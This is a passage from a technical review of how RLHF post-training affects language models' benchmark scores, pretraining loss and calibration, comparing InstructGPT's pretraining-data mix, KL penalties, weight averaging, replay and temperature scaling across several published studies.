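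| γ | Probability of "You're welcome" | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 1.22 |
| 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

The lowest possible loss is 0.67. The probability of "No problem" can no longer reach zero, because the pretraining term would fall without limit as it got closer. A KL penalty computed on the policy's own responses does not prevent this. The average reward is lower because the model gives the less rewarded reply more often.

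The two goals conflict here only because the same exchange appears in both kinds of data. Real chat prompts differ from most pretraining text, so the conflict could be small, though the network's shared weights make some conflict likely. A small conflict would fit the finding that mixing in pretraining data changed labelers' ratings very little.

The right value of $\gamma$ depends on the scale of the reward and on whether the code sums or averages the log-probabilities of a text's tokens, so other developers cannot simply copy the 27.8 that Ouyang and colleagues used.

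### The training procedure

Training went as follows:

1. Fine-tune GPT-3 on the demonstrations for two passes, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. Pick a learning rate that gives low loss on held-out examples of both kinds. The result is both the starting policy and the reference model for the KL penalty.
2. Sample responses to 512 prompts and score them with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. Subtract the KL penalty, with $\beta = 0.02$.
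3. Split these episodes into eight minibatches of 64. For each minibatch, compute the PPO gradients and then the gradients of the next-token loss on pretraining text, using eight pretraining examples per episode.
4. Multiply the pretraining gradients by 27.8, add them to the PPO gradients, and update the weights.
5. Repeat until the policy has trained on 256,000 episodes.

By the end of training, the policy has trained on about two million pretraining examples, drawn at random from the data used to train GPT-3. There are only about 31,000 distinct chat prompts, and each is used about eight times.

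OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the models, describes the mix as "a small fraction of the original data". The mix is small compared with GPT-3's pretraining data, but during reinforcement learning the pretraining examples outnumber the chat prompts and responses by eight to one. According to the announcement, the models available to customers were trained with a slightly different method, so the published scores may not match those models exactly.

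### How much pretraining text is enough

To choose $\gamma$, Ouyang and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with a range of values and tested them on SQuADv2 and DROP. Models trained with $\gamma$ at 20 or above recovered their lost performance, although some tasks were more sensitive to $\gamma$ than others. The reward on held-out prompts fell as $\gamma$ rose. The team settled on 27.8, which worked well at all three model sizes.

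The InstructGPT paper doesn't state whether these tests included worked examples. They probably did, because the final 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained with $\gamma$ at 27.8, recovered none of its lost performance on either test without examples.

Choosing $\gamma$ by its effect on SQuADv2 and DROP also makes the scores on those two tests weaker evidence that the method works. Translation and QuAC are better evidence, since Ouyang and colleagues don't mention using them to set $\gamma$. In the largest model, the mix recovered most of the lost performance on both, with and without examples in the prompt.

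The amount of pretraining text matters separately from its weight, because more text gives a less noisy gradient. Ouyang and colleagues tried three ratios of pretraining examples to episodes:

| Examples per episode | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | Pretraining loss often rose during training |
| 8 | Training took twice as long as without the mix |
| 32 | Labelers' ratings were better in preliminary tests, but training took several times longer |

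More pretraining text improved labelers' ratings, which is a little surprising because the extra text has nothing to do with following instructions. Noisy pretraining gradients may also disturb PPO, in which case a cleaner gradient estimate would help with both goals. The result is preliminary, and the paper gives no figures for it.

The pretraining data in the SFT stage seems to matter less. Ouyang and colleagues started PPO from models trained for one or two passes over the demonstrations, with 0%, 10% or 50% pretraining data. They found that only the 10% setting stood out in labelers' ratings, and they described PPO as not very sensitive to the choice. Because they compared the models by ratings, they could have missed differences in reading comprehension or translation.

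### Increasing the KL penalty instead

A larger KL penalty would be a simpler fix because it needs no pretraining data or second gradient. Ouyang and colleagues tested it on the 1.3-billion-parameter model with $\gamma$ set to zero. They raised $\beta$ as high as 2.0, 100 times the default, but the model still didn't fully recover on SQuADv2 or DROP, and its reward on held-out prompts fell considerably.

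The reference model in this experiment was GPT-3 itself, so damage already present in an SFT reference can't explain the failure. The InstructGPT paper reports similar results with either reference.

In theory, a $\beta$ of 2.0 should leave the reward with very little effect. In the "Thanks!" example, it would raise the probability of "You're welcome" only from 0.60 to 0.61. If the policy had come close to this theoretical optimum, it would have behaved almost exactly like GPT-3 on the chat prompts and still done worse on reading comprehension. This is possible because the penalty covers only the policy's own responses to those prompts.

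Training may also have left the policy far from the optimum. The policy started from an SFT model and had to move back to GPT-3 by learning from its own sampled responses, which is a noisy way to learn. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the pretraining data itself is critical for repairing the regressions. The experiment supports this as practical advice, at least for a small model, but it doesn't show which of the two reasons made the penalty fail.

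The KL penalty is still necessary when pretraining data is mixed in. Labelers gave poor ratings to models trained on the mix with a KL coefficient $\beta$ of 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. The penalty limits over-optimisation of the reward model on chat prompts, where the pretraining term has little direct effect.

### Longer runs and higher learning rates

Mixing in pretraining data slowed the decline in benchmark performance but did not stop it. Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for 512,000 episodes, twice the usual number, with three random seeds. On DROP and SQuADv2, the model started out better than GPT-3 but dropped slightly below it as training went on. They found no benefit from going past 256,000 episodes at this size, so in practice they could stop before much of the decline occurred.

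These runs also suggest how the unpublished starting model performed. If a 1.3-billion-parameter policy beat GPT-3 at the start of reinforcement learning, then two passes of SFT with some pretraining data had probably not lowered scores on these two tests, and PPO caused the later decline. The SFT baseline of the same size, trained for 16 passes, scored 46.6 on SQuADv2 with worked examples, 12 points below GPT-3. SFT can thus do as much damage as PPO or almost none, depending on how long it lasts and what else is in the data. This interpretation assumes that the long runs were also tested with worked examples.

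Pretraining data also made PPO more stable. Ouyang and colleagues tried learning rates from 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ on the two smaller models. Every run without pretraining data diverged at learning rates above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶, and adding the data made results less sensitive to the learning rate. A developer who doesn't care about SQuADv2 or translation might therefore still want to include pretraining data.

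### Costs of the mix

Adding the pretraining mix didn't change labelers' preferences much on prompts that customers had sent to earlier InstructGPT models. On prompts written for GPT-3, the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse than the plain PPO ones. Labelers' ratings also seemed insensitive to the exact value of $\gamma$. The reward model's scores fell as $\gamma$ rose, so a small drop in reward evidently need not make people like the responses less.

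TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, shows a clearer cost. These are percentages for the 175-billion-parameter models, as judged by other language models trained for the purpose:

| Prompt | Measure | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example questions and answers | true | 28.4 | 75.5 | 71.2 |
| Example questions and answers | true and informative | 25.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| Instruction to be careful | true | 57.0 | 87.9 | 81.5 |
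| Instruction to be careful | true and informative | 22.6 | 38.2 | 49.4 |
| Both | true | 43.8 | 94.4 | 61.0 |
| Both | true and informative | 24.2 | 58.8 | 31.5 |

The instruction tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain. This reply counts as true but uninformative, which is why the two measures can differ so much. The PPO-ptx model does worse than plain PPO on five of the six rows, and by more than 25 points on both measures when the prompt contains the examples and the instruction. It does better on the other row, where plain PPO often gives true but uninformative replies.

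The smallest model lost more from the pretraining mix. With example questions and answers, 31% of GPT-3's answers were true at that size, compared with 55% for PPO and 30% for PPO-ptx, so the mix removed the whole improvement. Human judges also rated the smallest PPO-ptx model slightly below GPT-3. Two researchers credited in the paper's acknowledgements pointed out that the automatic metrics overstated the PPO models' gains, so plain PPO's automatic scores are probably too high, and some of the apparent loss from the mix may come from that error.

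A drawback of this kind makes sense because the misconceptions in TruthfulQA appear in web text, and training a model to predict such text rewards it for repeating them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the mix may make undesirable behavior more likely on some tasks if the pretraining data contains that behavior. They suggest filtering toxic content out of the mix or adding synthetic instructions to it, and leave both for later work.

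Toxicity scores on the largest model hardly changed when PPO-ptx replaced PPO. They rose from 0.228 to 0.234 on ordinary prompts and fell from 0.205 to 0.196 when the prompt asked for a respectful completion.

Training the 175-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3 (a petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day). If mixing in pretraining data doubled the computation as well as the training time, it accounted for about 30 petaflop/s-days, or less than 1% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

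### Entropy and calibration

Ouyang and colleagues published no ECE or reliability diagram for any of these models. The closest they came was to measure, in two tests of social bias, how evenly a model divides its probability between two similar sentences. Winogender has 120 such pairs. In one, a mechanic tells a customer that either "he" or "she" has finished a repair. CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs, which differ in details such as a name associated with a particular ethnic group.

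They rescaled the probabilities of the two sentences so that they added up to one, and computed the entropy in bits:

$$H=-\sum_i P_i\log_2 P_i$$

An even split has an entropy of 1, and complete certainty has an entropy of 0. The purpose was to measure bias, on the view that an unbiased model should have no preference between the sentences. But the same numbers show how concentrated the model's probabilities are. These are the averages for the 175-billion-parameter models:

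| Test | Instruction in the prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender | none | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
| Winogender | be respectful | 0.796 | 0.479 | 0.527 | 0.696 |
| CrowS-Pairs | none | 0.410 | 0.241 | 0.326 | 0.413 |
| CrowS-Pairs | be respectful | 0.362 | 0.204 | 0.270 | 0.243 |

If a model split its probability the same way on every Winogender pair, GPT-3's average entropy would correspond to a probability of about 0.79 for the preferred sentence, compared with about 0.85 for plain PPO and 0.79 for PPO with the pretraining mix (PPO-ptx). The smaller models show the same pattern. Without an instruction, PPO-ptx's average entropy is within 0.01 bits of GPT-3's on both tests at all three sizes, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

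The SFT baseline has the lowest entropy in these rows. This fits the finding of He and colleagues that imitating example responses is enough to make a model overconfident, and this model had plenty of opportunity to memorise its demonstrations because it trained on them 16 times. PPO started from the other SFT model, whose entropy the paper doesn't report, so we can't conclude that PPO raised the entropy.

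The restored entropy is encouraging for calibration because the pretraining mix removed the extra concentration of probability that post-training had produced on these sentences. If the PPO-ptx model had returned to GPT-3's probabilities on every pair, it would have had the same calibration as GPT-3 on them.

An average entropy can't show that it did, because entropy ignores which option the model prefers. Take the earlier case in which "yes" follows a phrase 70% of the time:

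| Probability of "yes" | Entropy (nats) | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.95 |

A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 has the same entropy as the calibrated model, but its probabilities are reversed and its loss is the highest of the three. A model could also become more certain on some pairs and less certain on others without changing the average.

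Researchers who use entropy to study calibration therefore compare it with something else. A perfectly calibrated model's entropy per word would stay constant through a generated text, but *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) finds that GPT-2's changes as the text gets longer. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* compares entropy with log loss on human text. It reports that instruction tuning lowers the entropy but raises the loss, and that the largest tuned models have too little entropy. The InstructGPT paper gives no corresponding loss for the bias tests. A Winogender pair also has no right answer, so one can't check whether answers given a probability of 0.79 are correct 79% of the time.

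HellaSwag and RTE have right answers, and the models gave a probability to every option. Ouyang and colleagues could have computed the expected calibration error (ECE) of all four models from those results, but they report only accuracy.

The pretraining mix restored GPT-3's entropy on bare sentences, which resemble pretraining text, but not on the same sentences after an instruction, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. When the prompt asks for a respectful completion, the PPO-ptx model's entropy is 0.10 bits below GPT-3's on Winogender and 0.12 bits below it on CrowS-Pairs, where it is also lower than plain PPO's.

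## Later tests of the pretraining mix and its alternatives

Several developers have copied InstructGPT's pretraining mix, but few have published results from training without it. In one direct comparison under PPO, the mix reduced a drop in scores on a Chinese exam benchmark. A more thorough study, which used a different training method, compared replaying pretraining text with averaging a model's weights from before and after RLHF. Averaging gave a better trade-off between benchmark scores and reward on two of three groups of tests. These comparisons all used benchmarks and did not measure pretraining loss, and there appears to be no published test of whether a pretraining mix preserves calibration.

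### Qwen's pretraining gradient

Alibaba trained its first Qwen chat models with SFT and then PPO, using a KL coefficient of 0.04 and adding a pretraining gradient to reduce the alignment tax (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023, *Qwen Technical Report*). The gradient worked only with far more pretraining data than PPO data. Its coefficient also had to be tuned, because a large value lowered the policy's reward and alignment while a small one hardly reduced the tax. The team also found that the KL penalty was strong enough to counteract the tax on benchmarks other than code and mathematics, such as common sense and reading comprehension.

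The findings about quantity and coefficient broadly agree with InstructGPT's, although OpenAI's labelers hardly noticed changes in $\gamma$. Bai and colleagues publish no figures for the coefficient or the ratio of data, and no benchmark scores with the gradient switched off. They list scores for Qwen-Chat, but these probably belong to the SFT version, because the RLHF version has a separate name in their chart of the model family.

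### Why the KL penalty may have been enough for Qwen

On InstructGPT's 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a KL coefficient of 2.0 didn't fully restore the reading-comprehension scores. Several differences between the two projects could explain why 0.04 seemed to be enough for Qwen.

PPO may have damaged Qwen less in the first place. The PPO learning rate was 1 × 10⁻⁶, less than half the lowest rate Ouyang and colleagues tried on their smaller models. Alibaba had also included instruction data in the pretraining corpus, so the base model had already seen text resembling RLHF prompts. Learning to answer those prompts may therefore have changed Qwen less than it changed GPT-3.

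The coefficients aren't comparable either, since the two reward models may score on different scales. Bai and colleagues normalise their rewards and limit their claim to "this specific reward model".

Alibaba also doesn't say which model it compared the policy with. Ouyang and colleagues measured the alignment tax against GPT-3. If Alibaba measured it against the SFT model, the result would leave out any damage from SFT, and a KL penalty would have less damage to prevent.

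Bai and colleagues don't explain why code and mathematics are exceptions. One guess is that they need long, exact answers. A model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time would write a flawless 200-token program 82% of the time. If drift lowered the accuracy for each token to 99.8%, that figure would fall to 67%. The same drift would barely affect a multiple-choice answer.

InstructGPT remains the better evidence on the KL penalty because OpenAI, unlike Alibaba, published its scores. Still, Qwen is a reason to doubt that every PPO run needs pretraining data.

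### Other models trained with an extra loss

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports the most direct test of the pretraining mix outside OpenAI. The test used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with extra pretraining on Chinese text, scored on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects. Scores fell after PPO, and adding pretraining data reduced the fall.

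The paper shows this result in a bar chart and doesn't discuss the size of the effect. The chart's comparison is also unclear. It has separate bars for PPO-max, the paper's preferred version of PPO, and PPO-ptx, but the paper describes PPO-max as already including the pretraining loss. The PPO-max bar presumably comes from a run without that loss, since the comparison would otherwise make little sense.

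*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* also reports perplexity, but on the policy's own responses. This perplexity falls when a policy collapses into repetitive patterns, so a low value can indicate damage. The paper says that PPO with a KL penalty can improve responses while "barely modifying the language modeling", but its evidence is a KL divergence close to zero, which doesn't measure loss on ordinary text.

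InternLM2, an open model family, used a smaller mix. According to the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), the pretraining data amounted to only about half of the PPO data, with a coefficient of 0.5 on the pretraining loss and 0.01 on the KL penalty. The report gives scores before and after RLHF. These are for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Base | After SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
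| MMLU | 65.8 | 63.8 | 63.7 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 58.9 | 51.4 | 50.8 |
| NaturalQuestions (factual questions) | 42.2 | 24.5 | 24.1 |
| HellaSwag | 79.3 | 83.5 | 83.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.8 | 68.8 | 70.7 |
| MathBench, Chinese part | 37.4 | 43.1 | 38.0 |

RLHF changed most of these scores very little, except on the Chinese part of MathBench, though the score on the English part rose from 40.1 to 42.3. Scores changed much more between the base and SFT models, but those changes are harder to interpret because the developers mainly used perplexity to score base models on multiple-choice tests. The drop on NaturalQuestions could also partly reflect longer answers.

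The pretraining mix may have kept the changes during RLHF small, but the KL penalty or the learning rate, which was the same as Qwen's, could equally be the reason. We can't tell without a run that left out the mix. The scores also don't refute Alibaba's advice to use much more pretraining data, because InternLM2 may have needed little protection.

InternLM2's developers also kept long pretraining documents in both SFT and RLHF to preserve the model's ability to handle long inputs. They used books and GitHub repositories, and report that the long code documents improved coding as well.

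*Safe RLHF* (2023) includes a "PTX" loss, but Meta had not released LLaMA's pretraining data, so the researchers computed the loss on Alpaca, the set of instructions and responses they had used for SFT. Such a loss can keep the policy close to what it learned in SFT, but it doesn't train the policy to predict ordinary text. It could also harm calibration, since *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* found that SFT on Alpaca made a LLaMA model overconfident. When a paper or codebase mentions a PTX loss, readers therefore need to check which data it uses.

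### Averaging the weights

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared many remedies on one model. The most successful was also one of the simplest:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before RLHF, $\theta$ for the weights after it, and $\alpha$ for a number between 0 and 1. The formula applies to each weight separately, so a weight that was 0.50 before RLHF and 0.60 afterwards becomes 0.57 when $\alpha$ is 0.7. The result is a single model, the same size as the original. Averaging needs no pretraining data, and a developer can try many values of $\alpha$ without training again. But in this study $\theta_0$ is taken after SFT, so averaging can't repair damage done by SFT.

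Most of the experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B, partly because its pretraining data is public. After SFT on conversations with ChatGPT, Lin and colleagues trained it by rejection sampling fine-tuning instead of PPO. In each round, the model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best response to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those. They tracked three groups of benchmarks:

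- common sense and exam-style questions (ARC, RACE and PIQA)
- reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP)
- translation from French to English

As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse. Scores on the first group rose at first and then fell.

The researchers compared averaging with early stopping, penalties for changing the weights, LoRA, a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities, and several other methods. Varying the strength of each method produced models with different rewards and benchmark scores. All the methods reduced the tax but gave up some reward. For a given reward, averaging preserved benchmark scores better than nearly any other method.

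Lin and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ of 0.2, which they say reduces the tax without reducing alignment performance. Under their formula, that would keep only a fifth of the change RLHF made. Yet rewards in their plots are near the top of the range for values from 0.2 to 0.4, so in practice 0.2 may be the weight on the older model.

They also let the proportion vary between layers, and tested this version on Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, and its reading-comprehension score rose from 37.5 to 38.9. On a second Zephyr model, the win rate barely changed (11.3% to 11.5%) and reading comprehension rose from 41.2 to 42.5. These gains are small, but reading comprehension improved without lowering the win rate.

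### Why averaging might work

Lin and colleagues explain the result with a simplified classifier. Two models each rely on $n$ features of the input, of which $n_o$ are the same, and any feature can fail with probability $p$. Let $\xi^{(1)}$ be the average gain in accuracy from averaging the models when their tasks are similar, and $\xi^{(2)}$ the gain when the tasks are unrelated. Then

$$\xi^{(1)}-\xi^{(2)}=F_p\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)\,n}{\sqrt{n+n_o}}\right)-F_p\!\left((1-p)\sqrt{n}\right)\ge 0$$

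where $F_p$ is a cumulative distribution function, which never decreases as its argument grows. If the models share no features, the first argument is about 1.4 times the second. If they rely on exactly the same features, the arguments are equal and the difference disappears. Averaging therefore helps most when two models solve similar problems in different ways, because their features are less likely to fail together.

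A language model's early layers probably do similar work in a chat and in a reading test, such as representing the meanings of words. When the researchers averaged only the first eight of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers, both the reward and the benchmark scores improved. This result fits the theory, though the theory covers only a one-layer classifier.

The "Thanks!" example suggests another reason. In that example, RLHF raised the probability of "You're welcome" from 0.60 to 0.95 and the expected loss from 0.67 to 1.22 nats. If RLHF changed the weights only slightly, averaging the weights from before and after it equally should roughly halve the change in log-odds. The probability would then be 0.84 and the loss 0.84 nats, so the averaged model would keep about 70% of the gain in reward but only about 30% of the rise in loss.

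Doubling $\beta$ from 0.02 to 0.04 would give the same probabilities on this prompt, but the two methods differ on other text. Averaging reduces all the changes that RLHF made to the weights, including those that affect newspaper articles or translation, whereas the KL penalty applies only to the policy's own responses to RLHF prompts. Lin and colleagues don't make this argument, but they did compare averaging with KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 under PPO. A larger penalty prevented some of the loss in reading comprehension, but averaging prevented much more at the same reward. This agrees better with InstructGPT's results than with Qwen's.

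### Replay compared with averaging

Lin and colleagues tested replay by mixing random samples of OpenLLaMA's pretraining data into the fine-tuning data, in amounts from a quarter to four times the size of that data. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on translation and the common-sense tasks.

The result for the common-sense group is weak evidence against replay because all the models scored between roughly 54% and 55%. The difference on translation is more important because scores ranged from about 5 to 30 BLEU.

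The researchers suggest that the replayed text covered too little of the pretraining data to preserve every ability. They put the share at about 0.03%, but their own token counts give about 0.13% (four times 400 million tokens, or 1.6 billion, out of 1.2 trillion). Either way, poor coverage can't be the whole explanation, because InstructGPT's mix was also a small fraction of GPT-3's pretraining data, and with worked examples it recovered about three-quarters of the lost translation score.

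The experiment did not test PPO-ptx. The researchers trained the model on selected responses with ordinary SFT, and they changed the weight of the pretraining loss only by changing the amount of pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues set the weight and the amount separately. A large amount of pretraining text with a moderate weight might have done better.

OpenLLaMA-3B was also weak at reading comprehension throughout, with F1 scores below about 18. This study is therefore not enough reason to rule out replay for a developer with a larger model, access to its pretraining data and enough computing power. Averaging is the obvious first method to try for someone who has only the weights.

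### Forgetting under reinforcement learning and SFT

Reinforcement learning may need less protection than SFT, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that it usually caused less forgetting. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses (on-policy data), and training also lowers the probability of bad responses. Lambert describes a further experiment from Shenfeld and colleagues' paper that tried to separate the effects of these two features. On-policy data accounted for the whole difference in forgetting, and lowering the probability of bad responses had no discernible effect.

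*Retaining by Doing* also identifies on-policy data as the main cause, and finds the same advantage for reinforcement learning across several tasks and model families. The data need not be perfectly up to date. Sampling new responses at the start of each pass through the data might be enough to make SFT less destructive with modest extra computation.

Lambert gives an extreme example from another study, in which a model learned to navigate using directions such as north and east. On a version of the task that used left and right, its accuracy rose from 80.8% to 91.8% after reinforcement learning, but fell to 1.3% after SFT. The test measures transfer to a changed task rather than how well a model predicts text.

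These findings seem to conflict with InstructGPT, where PPO apparently did much more damage than the short SFT stage before it. One likely reason is that the newer studies mostly reward correct answers, whereas InstructGPT's PPO optimised a learned reward model over a long run. The comparison in *RL's Razor* also holds accuracy on the new task fixed, and a policy optimised further for reward can still drift a long way while training on its own samples. The starting model matters too. *Secrets of RLHF* reports that PPO severely damaged the language ability of a model that had not been through SFT.

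PPO's clipping can also limit forgetting in SFT. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) compare each token's current probability with its probability under a recent copy of the model. Once the ratio exceeds 1.28, they stop pushing that token's probability up until they update the copy. A token with probability 0.10 under the copy therefore gets no further push above 0.128.

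They fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on mathematics and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks and seven others. The table gives average scores:

| Model and tests | Before | SFT | SFT with KL penalty | Clipped SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 38.0 | 48.0 | 47.1 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other | 59.9 | 57.9 | 57.4 | 61.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 20.1 | 36.8 | 34.5 | 35.9 |
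| Llama-3.1-8B, other | 52.7 | 50.5 | 49.3 | 59.3 |

Clipping scored about one point lower in mathematics and did better on the other tests. The KL penalty didn't help. But nearly all the forgetting was on IFEval, a test of following instructions, where SFT cut Llama's score from 78 to 33. Plain SFT raised both models' average on the remaining tests. Zhu and colleagues therefore show that clipping can preserve an ability learned in earlier post-training, but not whether it preserves what a base model learned from ordinary text.

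### Pretraining data in current recipes

The pretraining gradient no longer seems to be a standard part of reinforcement learning. Lambert lists it among several additions that developers made to stabilise a particular setup and mostly dropped in the next generation of models. He also lists the addition of an ordinary next-token loss to DPO, but that loss applies to the preferred responses rather than to pretraining text.

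Developers of tool-using models are also dropping the KL penalty. GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up learning, and Lambert says the recipes for Kimi K2 to K3 have no reference model. In his group's work on models that operate a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the group left it out of the final recipe.

Newer methods often limit how far the policy moves from the version that generated the latest responses. This makes each update safer, but the reference moves with the policy, so the method doesn't pull the policy back towards the base model, and many small steps could still add up to a large change. Developers appear to rely more on on-policy training and on rewards for checkable answers, which Lambert considers much harder to over-optimise than learned reward models.

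Qwen's use of instruction data in pretraining also blurs the boundary between pretraining and post-training. A developer can either mix pretraining text into post-training, as OpenAI did, or put instruction data into pretraining so that post-training has less to change. No published work seems to compare the two approaches.

### Remedies not yet tested on loss or calibration

None of the tests of weight averaging, replay or clipping described here measured ECE or loss on held-out pretraining text. The closest evidence on calibration is about entropy. Clipping stopped entropy from collapsing during SFT, and the pretraining mix restored it in InstructGPT's bias tests.

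LoRA is an exception. It reduced the alignment tax in Lin and colleagues' experiments, and *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* found that it reduced the calibration damage from SFT.

A method may improve one measure more than another. In the earlier true-or-false example, post-training raised a model's confidence from 0.70 to 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at 70%. If averaging halved the change in log-odds, confidence would fall to 0.87. That would remove about 70% of the rise in log loss but only a third of the calibration error, and it would leave the benchmark score unchanged. Lin and colleagues could check this on ARC, RACE and PIQA, where every question has a fixed set of options and a known right answer.

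## Whether the predictive ability is lost or masked

Adjusting a single temperature can often remove a large part of a chatbot's overconfidence on exam questions, which shows that much of the information behind the base model's calibrated answers survives post-training. It is less clear whether the ability to predict ordinary text survives. Chatbots retrained on such text still predicted it worse than base models given the same training, but the published results don't show how much text the chatbots would have to train on to recover this ability.

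### How to tell the two apart

An ability is masked if a change too small to teach it brings it back. It is lost if bringing it back takes about as much data as learning it did. For pretraining loss, one can express this as a ratio:

$$R=\frac{N_{\text{recover}}}{N_{\text{learn}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{recover}}$ is the number of tokens of ordinary text that a chatbot needs to get back to its base model's loss. $N_{\text{learn}}$ is the number that the base model needed, during pretraining, to get from the chatbot's loss to its own final loss. Suppose a base model trained on 2 trillion tokens, reached a loss of 2.10 at the halfway point and finished at 2.00, and RLHF then raised its loss to 2.10. If a billion tokens bring the loss back to 2.00, $R$ is 0.001 and the ability was masked. If recovery takes a trillion tokens, $R$ is 1 and the ability was lost. A value in between would mean the model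 had lost part of the ability.

No study discussed here measured this ratio. The evidence comes from repairs, and the less information a successful repair adds, the more strongly it suggests that the ability was only masked. A temperature given to two digits adds about 7 bits, which is far too little to teach a model anything about medicine or law. The correct letters for 3,000 four-option questions add 6,000 bits, on top of the text of the questions, so fine-tuning on them might teach the skill again. To rule that out, a researcher would have to give a base model the same training or show that a handful of examples is enough. Weight averaging can't show whether the ability was lost or masked, because it adds back the old weights, which contain everything the new ones might have lost.

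Failure to restore the predictive ability is stronger evidence that it is lost when the intervention is larger. If adjusting the temperature fails, another small change might still work, but if long retraining on ordinary text fails, the ability is probably gone.

A lower ECE also does not prove that an ability has come back. Raising the temperature steadily lowers a model's average confidence on four-option questions towards 25%, so some temperature will make average confidence equal average accuracy, even if the model's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. A reliability diagram that follows the diagonal over a wide range of confidences is better evidence, as is a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

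### One temperature for several tests

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* has the earliest result, which is still among the most persuasive: dividing an RLHF model's logits by 2.5 largely fixed its calibration on three evaluations. On a two-option question, this temperature lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.76 and one of 0.99 to 0.86. The same temperature worked for all three evaluations, so the researchers can't have fitted it closely to any one of them. The paper also reports that models trained with the same recipe had gender-bias scores very similar to those of a base model run at a lower temperature, as one would expect if RLHF had mostly sharpened the probabilities.

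He et al. tried the same temperature on Llama-2-Chat 70B across seven tasks. It was a strong baseline, but the best temperature varied widely between tasks. They also fitted a temperature to each task using five labelled examples, which made calibration worse on some tasks because five answers are too few to estimate accuracy well. If the model happens to get all five right, log loss is minimised by the lowest temperature available, since there are no wrong answers to penalise overconfidence.

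Their solution was to fit the temperature to the base model instead of to the right answers:

$$\min_T \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x_i)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x_i)\big)$$

Here $p_T$ is the tuned model's distribution over the answer letters at temperature $T$, and each $x_i$ is a prompt that contains worked examples. This was the only method they tested that improved calibration on all seven tasks. It is close to a direct test of masking, because the base model is used only to set one temperature per task, and everything else in the predictions comes from the tuned model. The KL divergence remaining at the best temperature would be worth reporting next to the ECE, because it measures how much of the change a temperature can't undo.

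The need for different temperatures suggests that post-training sharpens some kinds of answer more than others. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, predict a separate temperature for every token. They fit the predictor on an ordinary SFT dataset and report that it improves calibration by 10–50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. This is weaker evidence of masking, because a trained predictor holds much more information than a single temperature and could learn which questions are hard. The predictor still can't change the order in which the model ranks the tokens at any position.

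### Where the order has changed

Changing the temperature can't correct the prediction where post-training has made the less common reply the more probable one, as in the example of the text message between friends. This may have happened with expressions of certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested whether RLHF models would hedge more at the maximum temperature, but they still preferred phrases expressing confidence to phrases expressing doubt.

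The paper's scores from one OpenAssistant reward model suggest a reason. Answers with no marker of confidence averaged 4.0, answers with a confident phrase 0.8, and answers with a doubtful one −1.9. If this reward model uses the usual logistic formula, the gap between the last two means it predicts a 94% chance that a labeler prefers the confident phrase. Training against such scores would make models rank hedges lower, however common they are in ordinary text. But the experiment doesn't compare the models with their base versions, which may have preferred confident phrases too.

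Temperature may also do little to restore a base model's variety. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) cites experiments in which temperature correlated only very weakly with the creativity of a model's text.

### Differences hidden by near-certainty

Some of the clearest evidence of masking is in an appendix to *Know When You're Wrong*, where Xie and colleagues list confidence and accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model whose post-training ended with reinforcement learning. They sorted its answers to BoolQ's yes-or-no questions by confidence and divided them into ten equal groups. These are six of the ten:

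| Group, from least to most confident | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.939 | 55.1% |
| 2 | 1.000 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 1.000 | 79.5% |
| 6 | 1.000 | 92.1% |
| 8 | 1.000 | 97.6% |
| 10 | 1.000 | 99.7% |

Confidence rounds to 1.000 in every group from the second up, yet accuracy rises by 35 points across those groups. The model's log-odds still distinguish answers that are likely to be correct from those that are less certain, but the probabilities are so close to 1 that the difference is invisible in practice. This pattern remained after further reinforcement learning.

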